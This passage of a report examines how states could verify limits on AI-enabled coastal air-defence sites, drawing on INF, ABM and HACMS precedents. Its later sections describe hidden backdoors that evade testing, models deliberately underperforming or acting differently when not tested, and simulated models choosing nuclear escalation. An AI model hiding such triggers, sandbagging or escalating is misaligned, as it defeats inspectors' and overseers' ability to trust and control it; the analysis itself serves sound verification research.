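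The American missile-defence sites in Romania and Poland don't meet that condition. They use Aegis Ashore, a land version of a warship system, and each site has 24 launch tubes for SM-3 interceptors. The tubes belong to the Mark 41 family, which American ships also use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. An SM-3 is about 6.6 metres long and a Tomahawk with its booster about 6.3 metres, so a tube that takes the interceptor is also long enough for the cruise missile.

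Russia argued that the Mark 41 launchers at the American sites in Europe could fire Tomahawks and therefore broke the INF Treaty. Under the treaty, once a launcher had contained or fired a banned type of missile, every launcher of that type counted as a launcher for it. The United States replied that a Tomahawk fired from a ship was not a ground-launched missile, so the long use of Tomahawks in Mark 41 tubes at sea did not trigger the rule. It added that the European sites lacked the software, fire-control hardware and support equipment to launch one. Russian inspectors could not have confirmed this by looking at the tubes.

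The United States left the INF Treaty on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later it fired a Tomahawk from a Mark 41 launcher on an island off California, and the missile flew more than 500 km. The Pentagon said the launcher was not configured like those at the Aegis Ashore sites in Romania and Poland, so the test didn't prove that those sites could fire Tomahawks. It did confirm Russia's broader point that the tubes themselves could be used to fire them from land.

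In January 2022 the United States offered to discuss a way for Russia to confirm there were no Tomahawks at the two sites. In return, Russia would have had to open two missile bases chosen by the Americans. The Spanish newspaper *El País* published the offer a few days later, and Russia invaded Ukraine that February before the two countries agreed on a method. Inspectors could have looked into 48 tubes in a day or so, but they would have learned only what was in them at the time. To monitor the tubes in the weeks between visits, they would have needed seals on them or cameras pointed at the loading cranes.

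### Krasnoyarsk: where a radar stands and which way it faces

Large radars are easier to check than launch tubes because nobody can hide them or turn them round. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), the ABM Treaty discussed in the previous section, allowed new early-warning radars only "along the periphery" of a country and "oriented outward". A border radar facing outward can warn of an attack but is badly placed to guide interceptors over the interior. The U.S. government's *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) notes that large radars take years to build and are key to a nationwide defence, so the other side would have plenty of warning of a breach.

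The Soviet Union broke the rule with a radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia. The Los Angeles Times (1988) described it as identical to half a dozen properly located Soviet stations but hundreds of miles from the Chinese border. The same equipment was legal on the coast, so the radar's location made it illegal, and American satellites could see that location without help from Soviet officials.

The dispute still lasted for years because the ABM Treaty had an exception based on purpose. The *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) barred the parties from deploying large phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, outside a few permitted roles. A radar was over the limit if its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square metres exceeded three million. The limit did not apply to radars for tracking objects in space, which could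 also be built anywhere and face any direction. Soviet officials said that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space.

Reagan (1987) rejected this explanation in a report to Congress, *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements*, and judged the radar to be designed mainly for detecting and tracking ballistic missiles. The radar filled the last gap in the Soviet warning network. The case for a violation was strong, but the evidence that Krasnoyarsk would guide interceptors was weaker. Aides and specialists quoted in the press article *Radar Site in Siberia Most Critical Pact Breach* said there was no sign that it was designed for that. The question did not have to be settled, because the location rule made an inland early-warning radar illegal whatever else it did.

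Soviet officials knew that the Americans were right. In an internal note of December 1986, the Soviet official Katayev (1986) wrote that the antenna faced inward, contrary to the treaty, and that the Americans were disputing the space-tracking explanation. In September 1987 a delegation from the US Congress visited the unfinished station. The following month Gorbachev announced a one-year halt to construction, but Reagan reported in December that only interior work remained, so it would be hard to tell whether construction had stopped. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze admitted an "open violation" in October 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. American officials saw signs of dismantling only in May 1990, about seven years after they first complained.

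The treaty should not make exceptions for declared purposes at the coastal sites. If the prover needs a radar to track satellites, the treaty should name that radar and give its position.

### The THAAD radar: two modes in one machine

THAAD is an American system for intercepting ballistic missiles near the end of their flight. When the United States placed a battery in South Korea in 2017 to defend against North Korean missiles, China objected mainly to its radar. The radar has two modes. In terminal mode it guides the battery's own interceptors, and analysts usually put its range at around 600 km, just about enough to reach the Chinese coast from the site at Seongju. In forward-based mode it watches for missiles soon after launch and passes tracking data to missile defences elsewhere, and estimates of its range in this mode often go up to 2,000 km. China feared that the radar would follow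 Chinese missiles early in their flight and help the United States shoot them down. American and South Korean officials answered that the radar would operate only in terminal mode.

The two modes use essentially the same hardware with different software and communications, and switching between them takes about eight hours, according to press reports. Inspectors therefore could not determine the radar's mode by measuring its antenna, and the mode could change within a day of their visit. They could still learn which part of the horizon the radar covers from the direction the antenna points, since one face cannot cover all of it.

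The same problem affects the power limit in the ABM Treaty. Suppose a coastal radar has an antenna of 12 square metres and an average power of 20,000 watts. The product is 240,000. To see twice as far while searching the same amount of sky in the same time, a radar needs 16 times that product, or 3.84 million. That is above the old ABM limit, and the larger antenna or power supply would be hard to conceal. But the operator could double the range by searching a sixteenth as much sky instead, which takes a software change. A limit on power and antenna size restricts the total amount of searching a radar can do, but the operator can still concentrate that searching on a smaller part of the sky.

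### A missile-defence interceptor that destroyed a satellite

In February 2008, the US Navy showed that software can change a weapon's function. An American spy satellite had failed soon after its launch in 2006 and was falling out of orbit with a tank of toxic fuel on board. The Navy decided to destroy it with an SM-3, an interceptor built to stop short- and medium-range ballistic missiles. In about six weeks, engineers rewrote software in the missile and in the Aegis combat system of the cruiser USS *Lake Erie* so that they could track and hit an object moving much faster than their usual targets. The ship then hit the satellite with its first shot, at an altitude of about 247 km.

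A missile-defence weapon had become an anti-satellite weapon, and an inspector who weighed and measured it would have found no change. Monthly visits, as in the coastal example, would also give too little warning of a six-week conversion, because in the worst case the neighbour would be ready only on day 50, eight days after the conversion was complete. The next conversion would be much faster, because the software would already exist.

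The hardware still limited what the missile could reach. This satellite was exceptionally low, and no software change would have let the same missile reach one at 800 km. Physical checks can therefore show the most a weapon could do with any software, while the software it runs determines what it does within those limits. The neighbour should judge the coastal interceptors by their physical limits and treat any promise that they will do less than those limits allow as a claim about software.

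### Interceptors in orbit

The American Golden Dome programme raises the same issue in space. In January 2025 President Trump ordered a missile shield for the United States, including interceptors in orbit that could hit missiles in the first minutes after launch. No treaty has banned space-based missile defences since the ABM Treaty ended in 2002. The Trump administration presents Golden Dome as a defence of the American homeland, but China's foreign ministry said in May 2025 that the plan had strong offensive implications, and China and Russia jointly warned that it would turn space into a battlefield.

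The same orbiting interceptor can be both a missile defense and an anti-satellite weapon. A missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, so the interceptor has to be fast to arrive in time, and design studies often assume that it can change its speed by 4 km/s or more. From an orbit 500 km up, a change of about 2.4 km/s is enough to climb to the height of geostationary satellites, which carry much of the world's military communications and missile warning. The climb takes around five hours, so an interceptor built to work for only a few minutes after release would need longer-lasting power. Satellites in low orbits are much easier to reach, and their paths are predictable, whereas a missile may be launched at any time.

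Other countries can count the interceptors and track their orbits with telescopes and radars. Inspectors could learn more before launch by measuring the fuel tanks and batteries and looking for a heat shield. A small interceptor without a heat shield would burn up on its way down, so the lack of one would be good evidence that it couldn't attack the ground. These checks couldn't show that the interceptor wouldn't be used against satellites. They also wouldn't answer the objection from the previous section that a missile shield helps its owner most after a first strike.

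### Measuring the coastal sites

Suppose the 200 coastal launchers stand at 50 sites and have 1,600 missiles in total, all in sealed canisters. The neighbour can count the launchers in satellite images, and its inspectors can weigh the canisters. Since a strike missile might weigh the same as an interceptor, the inspectors also open 20 canisters at random each month. If the prover had hidden 160 strike missiles among the 1,600, the inspectors would have an 88% chance of finding at least one in a single visit. If it had hidden 16, the chance would be only 18%, rising to about 91% over a year of monthly visits. Inspectors would probably find a large violation quickly, though a small one could take months, which suits Nitze's standard reasonably well.

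The radar's height also indicates what it can be used for, because the Earth's curve hides low objects. A radar can detect targets out to about 4.12 × (√*h* + √*H*) km, where *h* is the height of the antenna and *H* the height of the target, both in metres. From a 25-metre mast, it can detect the top of a 16-metre ship out to about 37 km. Over the neighbour's shore, 150 km away, it can detect aircraft above about 1,000 metres. The prover therefore can't use the radar to find ships 100 km out, but can watch aircraft climbing away from the neighbour's coastal airfields.

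These checks can support several articles of the model clause. Inspectors can confirm the number of launchers, establish an upper bound on the missiles' range and see that the jammers are fixed to the ground. To cheat on any of these, the prover would have to move or rebuild heavy equipment. Lamberth and Scharre recommend rules of this kind for AI-enabled weapons, because a "smart" weapon may look just like a "dumb" one. They suggest limiting a weapon's size, weight, endurance or payload and leaving each state free to choose its software.

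On the coast, that approach protects the neighbour's territory, but the safety of ships within 100 km of the launchers still depends on the command software. The radar's short range against ships gives them little protection, because a drone or satellite could find a ship 80 km out and send its position over the network. If the prover also removed the software's minimum target speed, the site would become an anti-ship battery. Measuring the missiles, tubes and antennas wouldn't reveal the change, and the prover could restore the old software before the next visit.

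Measurements of equipment also cannot show what the AI model is doing. A computer could have the same size, weight and power supply whether its model only ranks incoming missiles or also plans air raids. The radar tracks it receives are equally useful for defending a port and for choosing when to attack an airfield. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can compare physical measurements with an objective standard, as they did with the SS-25, and that AI has no equivalent yet. A standard for a model would have to be based on its behaviour in tests, and a model can behave differently when it is not being tested.

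## Testing what the AI model can do

The model clause for the coastal sites places no limit on the AI model itself and only requires the prover to give notice before changing it. Suppose the neighbour wants such a limit, and the two governments add an eighth article requiring that no model at a site be able to plan a strike or pick out targets on the ground. Inspectors would check this with capability tests, which measure what a model can do, whatever the prover has declared.

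Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, name three difficulties in testing another country's model: confirming that it is the right model, keeping the process secure for both sides, and making the tests effective. The first two are computer security problems. Even if engineers solved them, Scher and Thiergart expect that testers would still be unable to check many important properties, because the science of testing models is young.

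### A test procedure

The two governments first have to agree on what counts as a prohibited ability. "Plan a strike" is too vague to score, so the definition needs a specific task, a way of marking it and a threshold. For example, the inspectors might give the model a map, a list of 20 aircraft and the positions of a defender's radars, and ask it to plan a raid. They might count the plan as usable if two out of three retired officers from neutral countries approve it. For target selection, the model might fail if it finds more than 60% of the aircraft shelters in a set of satellite images.

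The inspectors then write test questions that the prover has not seen. Harack and colleagues warn that a published test lets a prover "teach to the test", and recommend that states keep their own private ones. The questions also have to require the knowledge they are meant to test. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a widely used four-choice test of weapons-related biology, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They removed every question that three models could answer from the answer choices alone.

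The next step is elicitation, in which testers try to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. The two sides could agree on a budget for this, such as four engineers for two weeks with mapping software and 1,000 chip-hours for further training. The budget should at least match the effort the prover could make before the neighbour had time to respond. The inspectors should also test the model together with any others at the site, because, as Harack and colleagues point out, a prover could combine smaller models into a much more capable system.

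Finally, the inspectors run the tests and report each result with its uncertainty and the elicitation behind it. A report on the coastal model might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Elicitation | Usable strike plans out of 50 | 95% confidence range for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions only | 0 | 0–7% |
| Worked examples and mapping software | 6 | 5–24% |
| Two days of further training on old strike plans | 34 | 53–80% |

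Inspectors who stopped after the first row would have passed the model. The second row shows a clear breach, because the model produced usable plans without any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. The prover could dispute the third row by saying that the inspectors themselves taught the model to plan strikes. Under Nitze's standard that objection hardly matters, because if two days of training are enough, the conversion time is about two days, and the neighbour needs 20 days to respond.

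### Why the result is lopsided

Testing can show that a model is able to write good strike plans, but a model that writes none may either lack the ability or need to be asked differently. Users often keep discovering what a model can do for months after its release, so Harack and colleagues treat every test result as a lower bound on ability. A prover could also deliberately make a model underperform in tests, and Harack and colleagues warn that known techniques may not detect this.

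Statistics can put a limit on how often a model misbehaves, under certain conditions. Suppose that inspectors run 3,000 independent trials and see no prohibited behaviour. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of seeing nothing is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 3,000 times. The 95% limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

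The inspectors can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. For any large number of trials without a failure, the upper limit at that confidence is about three divided by the number of trials. Lowering this limit to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

The trials also have to be independent. If the inspectors wrote 100 scenarios and reworded each one 30 times, and the model's behaviour depended only on the scenario, they would in effect have run only 100 trials, and the limit would be 3%. The limit from 3,000 independent trials would also rise, from 0.1% to 0.125%, if the markers overlooked a fifth of the prohibited answers.

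More seriously, the limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model writes strike plans only for requests worded in a certain way, and one request in a million has that wording by chance. A random sample of 3,000 requests has a 0.3% chance of including one, but an operator who knows the wording can get a strike plan every time. The calculation is therefore useful for estimating the risk of accidents, such as the model mistaking an airliner for a missile, but of little use for judging what the prover could do on purpose.

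### Why air defence and attack planning share skills

An air-defence model has to decide how to share out a limited number of interceptors. Suppose two missiles are approaching. One would do 10 units of damage to a port and the other 4 units to a depot. The battery has three interceptors left, each with a 70% chance of stopping the missile it is fired at. If the model assigns *x* interceptors to the first missile and *y* to the second, the expected damage is:

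10 × 0.3ˣ + 4 × 0.3ʸ

Firing all three at the first missile leaves an expected damage of 4.27. Firing one at the first and two at the second leaves 3.36. The best choice is to fire two at the first and one at the second, which leaves 2.1.

Now suppose an attacker has three missiles, each with a 70% chance of destroying its target, and the enemy has an airfield worth 10 and a fuel depot worth 4. The formula gives the value that survives the attack, and the best choice is again two and one, with two missiles aimed at the airfield and one at the depot. Military planners call both versions the weapon-target assignment problem. A treaty that banned models from solving it would also ban good air defence.

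Many skills are useful for both defence and attack, including recognising objects, predicting where they will go and timing a response. Tests should concentrate on attack skills that are of little use to an air-defence battery, such as recognising aircraft shelters from above, routing bombers around radars and estimating the damage a warhead does to a runway. But a general-purpose model has probably learned a good deal about these skills from its training data, and an operator can supply more information in the instructions.

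Military use of general-purpose models suggests the same overlap, though public evidence covers plans and partnerships more than operations. Fujimoto and Benz report that defence contractors have built command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* lists contractors that have partnered with makers of general-purpose models: Anduril with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft, and Lockheed Martin with Meta.

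The US Department of Defense's strategy for connecting its command networks, known as JADC2, has three functions: "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is used mainly in the second, to organise incoming information so that commanders can decide faster. A commander could use that information to defend a port or to attack one. The strategy covers land, sea and air, and one of its priorities is to bring in nuclear command and control.

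A model may not need adapting to change roles. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which five off-the-shelf language models led simulated countries. The models could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear escalation.

### Making a model narrower

A prover might offer a model that had never learned to plan attacks. The best evidence on whether this is possible comes from biology and medicine. O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters (weights) from scratch, after removing every document that contained two or more terms from a list linked to biological weapons, about 8% of the total. The models did badly on questions about biological weapons but did as well on other subjects as models trained on the unfiltered data.

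O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by training the filtered models on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But it took only about 17 hours on two chips, and a state with 1,000 such chips could do the same amount of computing in about two minutes. O'Brien and colleagues accept that this is not much training, and think a shortage of good text may be the bigger obstacle. The biology test and its training material came from a larger collection of tests and texts that cost over $200,000 to make. But a defence ministry that wanted to teach a model about strikes would have its own plans and manuals to train it on.

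Another weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still answer well when given a passage containing the answer, as O'Brien and colleagues found. An operator on the coast could supply a targeting manual in the same way. Circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of a chosen subject, did prevent this, but when used without filtering it quickly stopped working after further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined further training with passages containing the answers.

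Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep a model from learning medicine while letting it learn biology. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, did only as well on medical text as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. It scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and in biology it did slightly worse than an unfiltered model.

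One study compared filtering a model's training data with unlearning, which trains an existing model to lose an ability. The unlearned model needed only one-thirteenth as much retraining text as the best filtered model to recover its medical ability. A verifier should therefore prefer a model whose training data the prover filtered from the start, but should not treat either method as permanent.

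Separating air defence from attack planning would probably be harder than separating biology from medicine. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as a readiness to write abusive text. Filtering might therefore remove a table of warhead effects on runways, but deciding how to use scarce resources against an opponent is a general skill that a model could still learn from chess books and business histories.

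*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) leaves open whether filtering training data can separate closely intertwined abilities, such as attack and defence in cybersecurity, and whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data. Filters also miss some material, and a small amount can be enough to teach a model a skill. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, learned basic French from stray phrases in English web pages.

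### Hidden behaviour that no efficient test will find

More thorough testing does not always help. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a model's builder can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find, meaning no test whose running time stays manageable as the model grows. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

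One of their constructions works for any model and uses a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The altered model checks for a valid signature in the fine detail of its input, such as the last decimal places of an aircraft's position. If it finds one, it gives whatever answer the key holder wants, and otherwise it behaves normally. Inspectors who can only send the model inputs and read its outputs would have to forge a signature to find a single input on which it misbehaves. Further training doesn't necessarily remove the behaviour.

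Inspectors with access to the weights might notice the added components. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore described a second method, in which the builder follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. Even inspectors with all the weights and training data could not efficiently tell the altered model from a clean one. This proof covers certain simple types of network but not large language models.

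*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) found a limit to hiding behaviour that enters a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples taught the model when to misbehave, inspectors with as many labelled examples can repeat the training and learn the same rule. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could install only secret rules that an inspector could also recover.

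This would help a state that feared someone had tampered with its training data. It helps much less against a prover who trains the model, because that prover can alter the weights directly and has no reason to give inspectors examples of the inputs that trigger the hidden behaviour.

Inspectors can sometimes weaken hidden behaviour without finding it. In a 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested adding random noise to inputs. In the coastal example, rounding every position to the nearest 50 metres would remove a signature hidden in the last decimal places, but a prover who knew about the rounding could hide the signature in larger changes. Goldwasser and colleagues also suggested checking the training run, with the verifier supplying the random numbers. That requires the prover to use an agreed training method and do considerably more computing.

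*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) later proved that for some tasks one can reduce or remove hidden behaviour without detecting it. Whether this works depends on the mathematical properties of the task's correct answers. The method would be hard to apply to strike planning, which has no single correct answer.

### Looking inside the model

Instead of relying on behaviour, inspectors could try mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal parts produce its outputs. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) say it is not clear that current methods are good enough for the most important failures that behavioural tests miss.

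One popular method breaks a model's internal activity into "features", each ideally corresponding to a concept. One known problem, according to Barez and colleagues, is that the features can change with the random numbers used to start the analysis. Two teams could therefore study the same coastal model and disagree about whether it has a feature for "airfield".

Finding a concept inside a model also doesn't prove that the model can use it. Rathi and Radford trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to pick out medical words from their filtered models' internal activity. The probe worked almost as well as one on an unfiltered model, even though the filtered models scored near chance on medical exams. Inspectors who relied on the probe might have concluded that the filtering had failed.

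Fujimoto and Benz conclude that interpretability does not yet provide evidence that AI experts would universally accept. In an arms control dispute, the experts would also work for rival governments. The neighbour's experts might say part of a model was for selecting targets, and the prover's experts could say it was for recognising airports to protect airliners. Inspectors settled the question for the SS-25 with a measurement, but neither side could settle this argument that way.

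### What tests and proofs can still establish

Capability tests would still catch a crude violation. Inspectors would need only an afternoon to show that the prover had installed an ordinary general-purpose model that planned strikes on request. Tests can also estimate how reliably a model handles everyday radar traffic, and repeating them after an update can reveal new abilities. But most capable general-purpose models would probably fail the eighth article, and one that passed might need only a few days of training to gain the missing skills. The neighbour would do better to ask for a small model built only to sort radar tracks. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest capping the size of large models somewhat below that of the smallest model that could pose a significant threat.

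A tracking model needs only a few numbers as input, such as speed and distance, and can return a single threat score, so it cannot write a raid plan. It can also be small enough for a formal mathematical proof that it has a certain property for every input in a given range.

Here is a toy example with two internal units. Let *v* be a target's speed in metres per second, between 0 and 400, and *d* its distance in kilometres, between 0 and 75. The network calculates:

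*a* = max(0, 2*v* − *d* − 60)

*b* = max(0, 100 − *v*)

score = *a* − *b* ÷ 2

The AI model recommends firing only if the score is above zero. The inspectors want to prove that it never recommends firing at anything moving at 40 metres per second or less, the threshold in the model clause. At those speeds 2*v* is at most 80, so *a* is at most 20. Meanwhile *b* is at least 60, so half of it is at least 30. The score is therefore never higher than −10. This arithmetic covers every possible speed and distance in the range, which no number of trials could do.

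For larger networks, a computer has to do the arithmetic. In 2017, researchers at Stanford University used a method called Reluplex to check networks designed for ACAS Xu, a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. Each network had five inputs and 300 internal units. Each unit can be on or off, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 followed by 90 zeros. Reluplex could rule out most of them without trying them one by one. The researchers proved that the networks had some of the safety properties they checked, and found inputs that violated others.

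Such a proof also covers inputs that the prover has chosen in secret, so a hidden signature could not make a network break the proven rule. This is consistent with the 2022 result on undetectable behaviour, because a complete proof is not an efficient test. The time it takes can grow exponentially with the number of units, which makes it impractical for a model with billions of weights. No one knows how to write "never helps to plan a strike" as an inequality, either.

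The proof does not establish that the inputs are accurate. If the radar software reported a ship moving at 10 metres per second as an aircraft moving at 200, the toy network could recommend firing at it without breaking the rule. The prover could also run a general-purpose model on another computer at the site. The harm that model could do would depend on whether the launchers accepted its orders.

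## Restricting what the AI can command

If inspectors can show that a model's output never reaches a prohibited effector, they don't have to determine what the model can do. The prover could then run any model, including one that planned strikes on request, and the inspectors would study the path between the model and the weapons.

### Zones and checkpoints

Mittelsteadt proposed a scheme for checking which functions of a weapon system an AI could control. A weapon system consists of subsystems, such as navigation, targeting and firing, which often have their own software, and inspectors need to see only a few of them. The prover places those few in verification zones, where inspectors may examine the hardware and code and trace where commands come from. The rest stay secret in quarantine zones, where inspectors must assume that an AI controls everything. If a command can arrive from a quarantine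 zone, inspectors must treat the function it controls as possibly under AI control.

Mittelsteadt's example is a drone that must not use force without a human decision. Its weapon release goes in a verification zone and its fuel management in a quarantine zone. An inspector traces every input to the weapon release back to its source, and the drone passes if all the inputs come from open subsystems that contain no AI.

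The prover can separate two zones with an air gap, meaning that no wire or radio link connects them. If the zones are connected, commands have to pass through a checkpoint, an interface that lets through only certain instructions from certain sources. The checkpoint may slow the system, but it gives inspectors a short program to read instead of a long one. Mittelsteadt describes a "centaur checkpoint", which might let a navigation AI send target coordinates but block any order to fire. A coastal site needs the opposite arrangement, which lets the model propose when to fire but not supply the coordinates.

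Mittelsteadt would treat the operating system as a black box, because states guard it closely. But an operating system controls the memory of every program, so a secret one could rewrite a checkpoint running on the same computer. To prevent this, the prover would have to give the checkpoint its own computer or run it on an operating system that both sides can read. Mittelsteadt accepts that many existing weapons are too interconnected to divide in this way and expects states to make the changes gradually, as they build new systems.

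### Tracing a fire command

On the coast, the checkpoint could be a gate, a small computer wired between the command computer and the launchers. It would take over the target checks that the model clause assigns to the command software. A fire command would then travel as follows:

| Step | What it passes on | Zone | What inspectors may open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar turns echoes into tracks | Position, speed and heading | Quarantine | The output cable and message format |
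| Model ranks the tracks | A track number | Quarantine | Nothing |
| Officer approves | The track number, digitally signed | Verification | The console and its wiring |
| Gate checks the track | Permission to fire, or nothing | Verification | All hardware and code |
| Launcher fires | The missile | Verification | The firing circuit and every wire into it |
| Guidance link steers the missile | The target's latest position | Verification | The transmitter and every wire into it |

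The model sends only a track number, such as 417, and the gate looks up that track in data straight from the radar. If the model could supply the position and speed itself, it could describe a harbour as an incoming missile.

The guidance link needs the same protection as the launcher. Otherwise the model could get permission to fire at a real aircraft and then steer the missile into a ship.

The radar is a weak point because its signal processing is secret, so inspectors must assume that an AI could insert false tracks there. One remedy is to add a second radar of an old type, whose design the prover no longer needs to hide. The gate would permit a shot only if both radars showed an object in roughly the same place. An old radar probably has a shorter range, so the site would have to wait longer before firing.

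### One-way links

Article 4 of the model clause lets a site send its tracks only to other declared sites. The simplest way to comply is to have no link to anywhere else, but the site would then lose warnings from distant radars. A one-way link into the site can restore them. It is typically an optical fibre with a light source at the sending end and only a detector at the site's end, so no software change can make it carry data out.

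A one-way link into a site brings in warnings and prevents the site from sending targets to bombers, but it also lets a distant headquarters send orders. A one-way link out of the site blocks those orders but lets the site send out its tracks. The coastal sites would do best with two-way links to each other and inward links from everywhere else, provided that the gate checks every order to fire. The national command would then receive no data from its batteries, so officers would have to report by telephone.

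### The gate as a rule

Let *d* be the target's distance from the prover's coast, *h* its height, *v* its speed and *c* its closing speed, meaning how fast *d* is shrinking. The gate permits a shot only if all four conditions hold:

- *d* is no more than 75 km;
- *h* is no more than 30 km;
- *v* is more than 40 metres per second;
- *c* is above zero, and *d* ÷ *c* is no more than 300 seconds.

The height limit rules out satellites. The last condition means that the target would reach the coast within five minutes if it kept going as it was. Here is how the rule would treat a cruise missile, a warship and a patrol aircraft:

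| Target | *d* | *h* | *v* | *c* | *d* ÷ *c* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise missile | 30 km | 0.05 km | 250 m/s | 240 m/s | 125 s | Permitted |
| Warship | 60 km | 0 km | 10 m/s | 10 m/s | 6,000 s | Blocked |
| Patrol aircraft flying along the coast | 50 km | 5 km | 180 m/s | 0 m/s | – | Blocked |
| The same aircraft after turning towards the coast | 50 km | 5 km | 180 m/s | 180 m/s | 278 s | Permitted |

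The patrol aircraft is ambiguous because it is in international airspace, and its turn may be the start of an attack or the end of a routine leg. The gate can establish that something is flying quickly towards the coast, but not that it is hostile, so the gate would also permit a shot at an airliner on its way to the prover's own airport.

The neighbour could ask for a limit of 22 km, roughly the width of territorial waters. That would protect its patrols, but a cruise missile flying at 250 metres per second covers 22 km in 88 seconds, compared with 300 seconds for 75 km. The prover would probably refuse to give up so much time.

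### What seL4 and HACMS have achieved

A gate is useful only if other software cannot tamper with it. The best evidence that engineers can ensure this comes from seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that controls memory and communication between programs). It has 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code (Heiser 2026, *seL4*), whereas mainstream operating systems have tens of millions. Its developers proved mathematically that the code does what its specification says. They also proved that, when correctly configured, seL4 stops a program from reading or changing data without permission and from denying other programs the resources they are entitled to. Another proof covers the compiled program, so these guarantees hold even if the compiler is faulty or malicious.

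The first of these protections matters most for the gate. If the model and the gate shared a computer running seL4, the model could not alter the gate's code or memory, however capable it was.

The proofs assume that the hardware behaves as expected, that the specification means what people think it means, and that the program that checks the proofs is correct (Heiser 2020, *The seL4 Microkernel*). Heiser worries least about the proof checker. In arms control the hardware is the greatest concern, because the party proving compliance supplies it.

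The proofs also apply only to a single processor core. The seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* lists other omissions, including debugging interfaces, the kernel's startup and the hardware that controls which parts of memory an attached device can reach. A network card that can write directly to memory might therefore overwrite the gate, unless its driver is verified or, as the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* suggests, a verified component checks what it does. Sison's *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification* describes a long-standing gap between the kernel's proofs and proofs about programs that run on it, so proofs of the gate and of seL4 would not yet combine into a single proof. For the coastal sites, running the gate on a separate computer is the safer choice.

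The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, tested seL4 on aircraft in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how a red team of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the unmodified vehicles with full access to their documents and source code. The team took control of a small quadcopter in flight and broke into Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, Boeing's engineers had been confident that the helicopter was immune.

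The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved that it would ignore any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that it would eventually act on every valid message it received. A prover would want a similar guarantee that the gate never blocks a permitted shot. The red team failed to break into the rebuilt quadcopter when given another six weeks.

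The next test is closer to the problem of an untrusted AI. The researchers used seL4 to divide the aircraft's mission computer into partitions and gave the red team administrator rights in the one that ran the camera. On the quadcopter, the red team destroyed the camera software in flight but couldn't escape the partition or disrupt the flight. They couldn't escape the camera partition on the Little Bird either.

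HACMS later added a geofence, a small verified program that overrides any command that would take the aircraft outside a set area. Neither malware loaded by a maintenance worker nor an infected camera could make the Little Bird leave its area. The geofence is the closest real precedent for the coastal gate, because it limits where a machine can go regardless of what its other software commands. In February 2017 the helicopter flew with people on board while rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick attacked its systems. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by seL4's developers, reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but not the safety of the flight.

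The trials also show how an untrusted component can influence the helicopter without escaping its isolation. The Little Bird's camera can lock on to a point on the ground, work out its coordinates and guide the helicopter into an orbit above it, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An infected camera could therefore send a false position over a permitted channel. The mission software checked the camera's data for this reason, and the geofence limited the damage if a false position got through.

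Arms control breaks one of HACMS's main assumptions. The programme mostly dealt with remote attackers who had no physical access to the aircraft, and it assumed the hardware was correct. On the coast, the party likely to cheat owns the hardware and can open it at any time. HACMS is good evidence that a model could not break out of its zone, but it leaves open whether the prover could let the model out.

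### Why engineers can prove a gate correct but not a large model

A proof needs a precise statement of what the program should do. Fisher and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of writing this statement partly explains why the seL4 microkernel took 13 person-years to build and verify, while CompCert, a verified compiler, took three. A compiler is correct if the program it produces behaves like the one it was given, but a microkernel's correct behaviour takes far longer to write down. The gate's rule takes four lines, but nobody has yet defined a ban on helping to plan strikes precisely enough to prove that a large model meets it.

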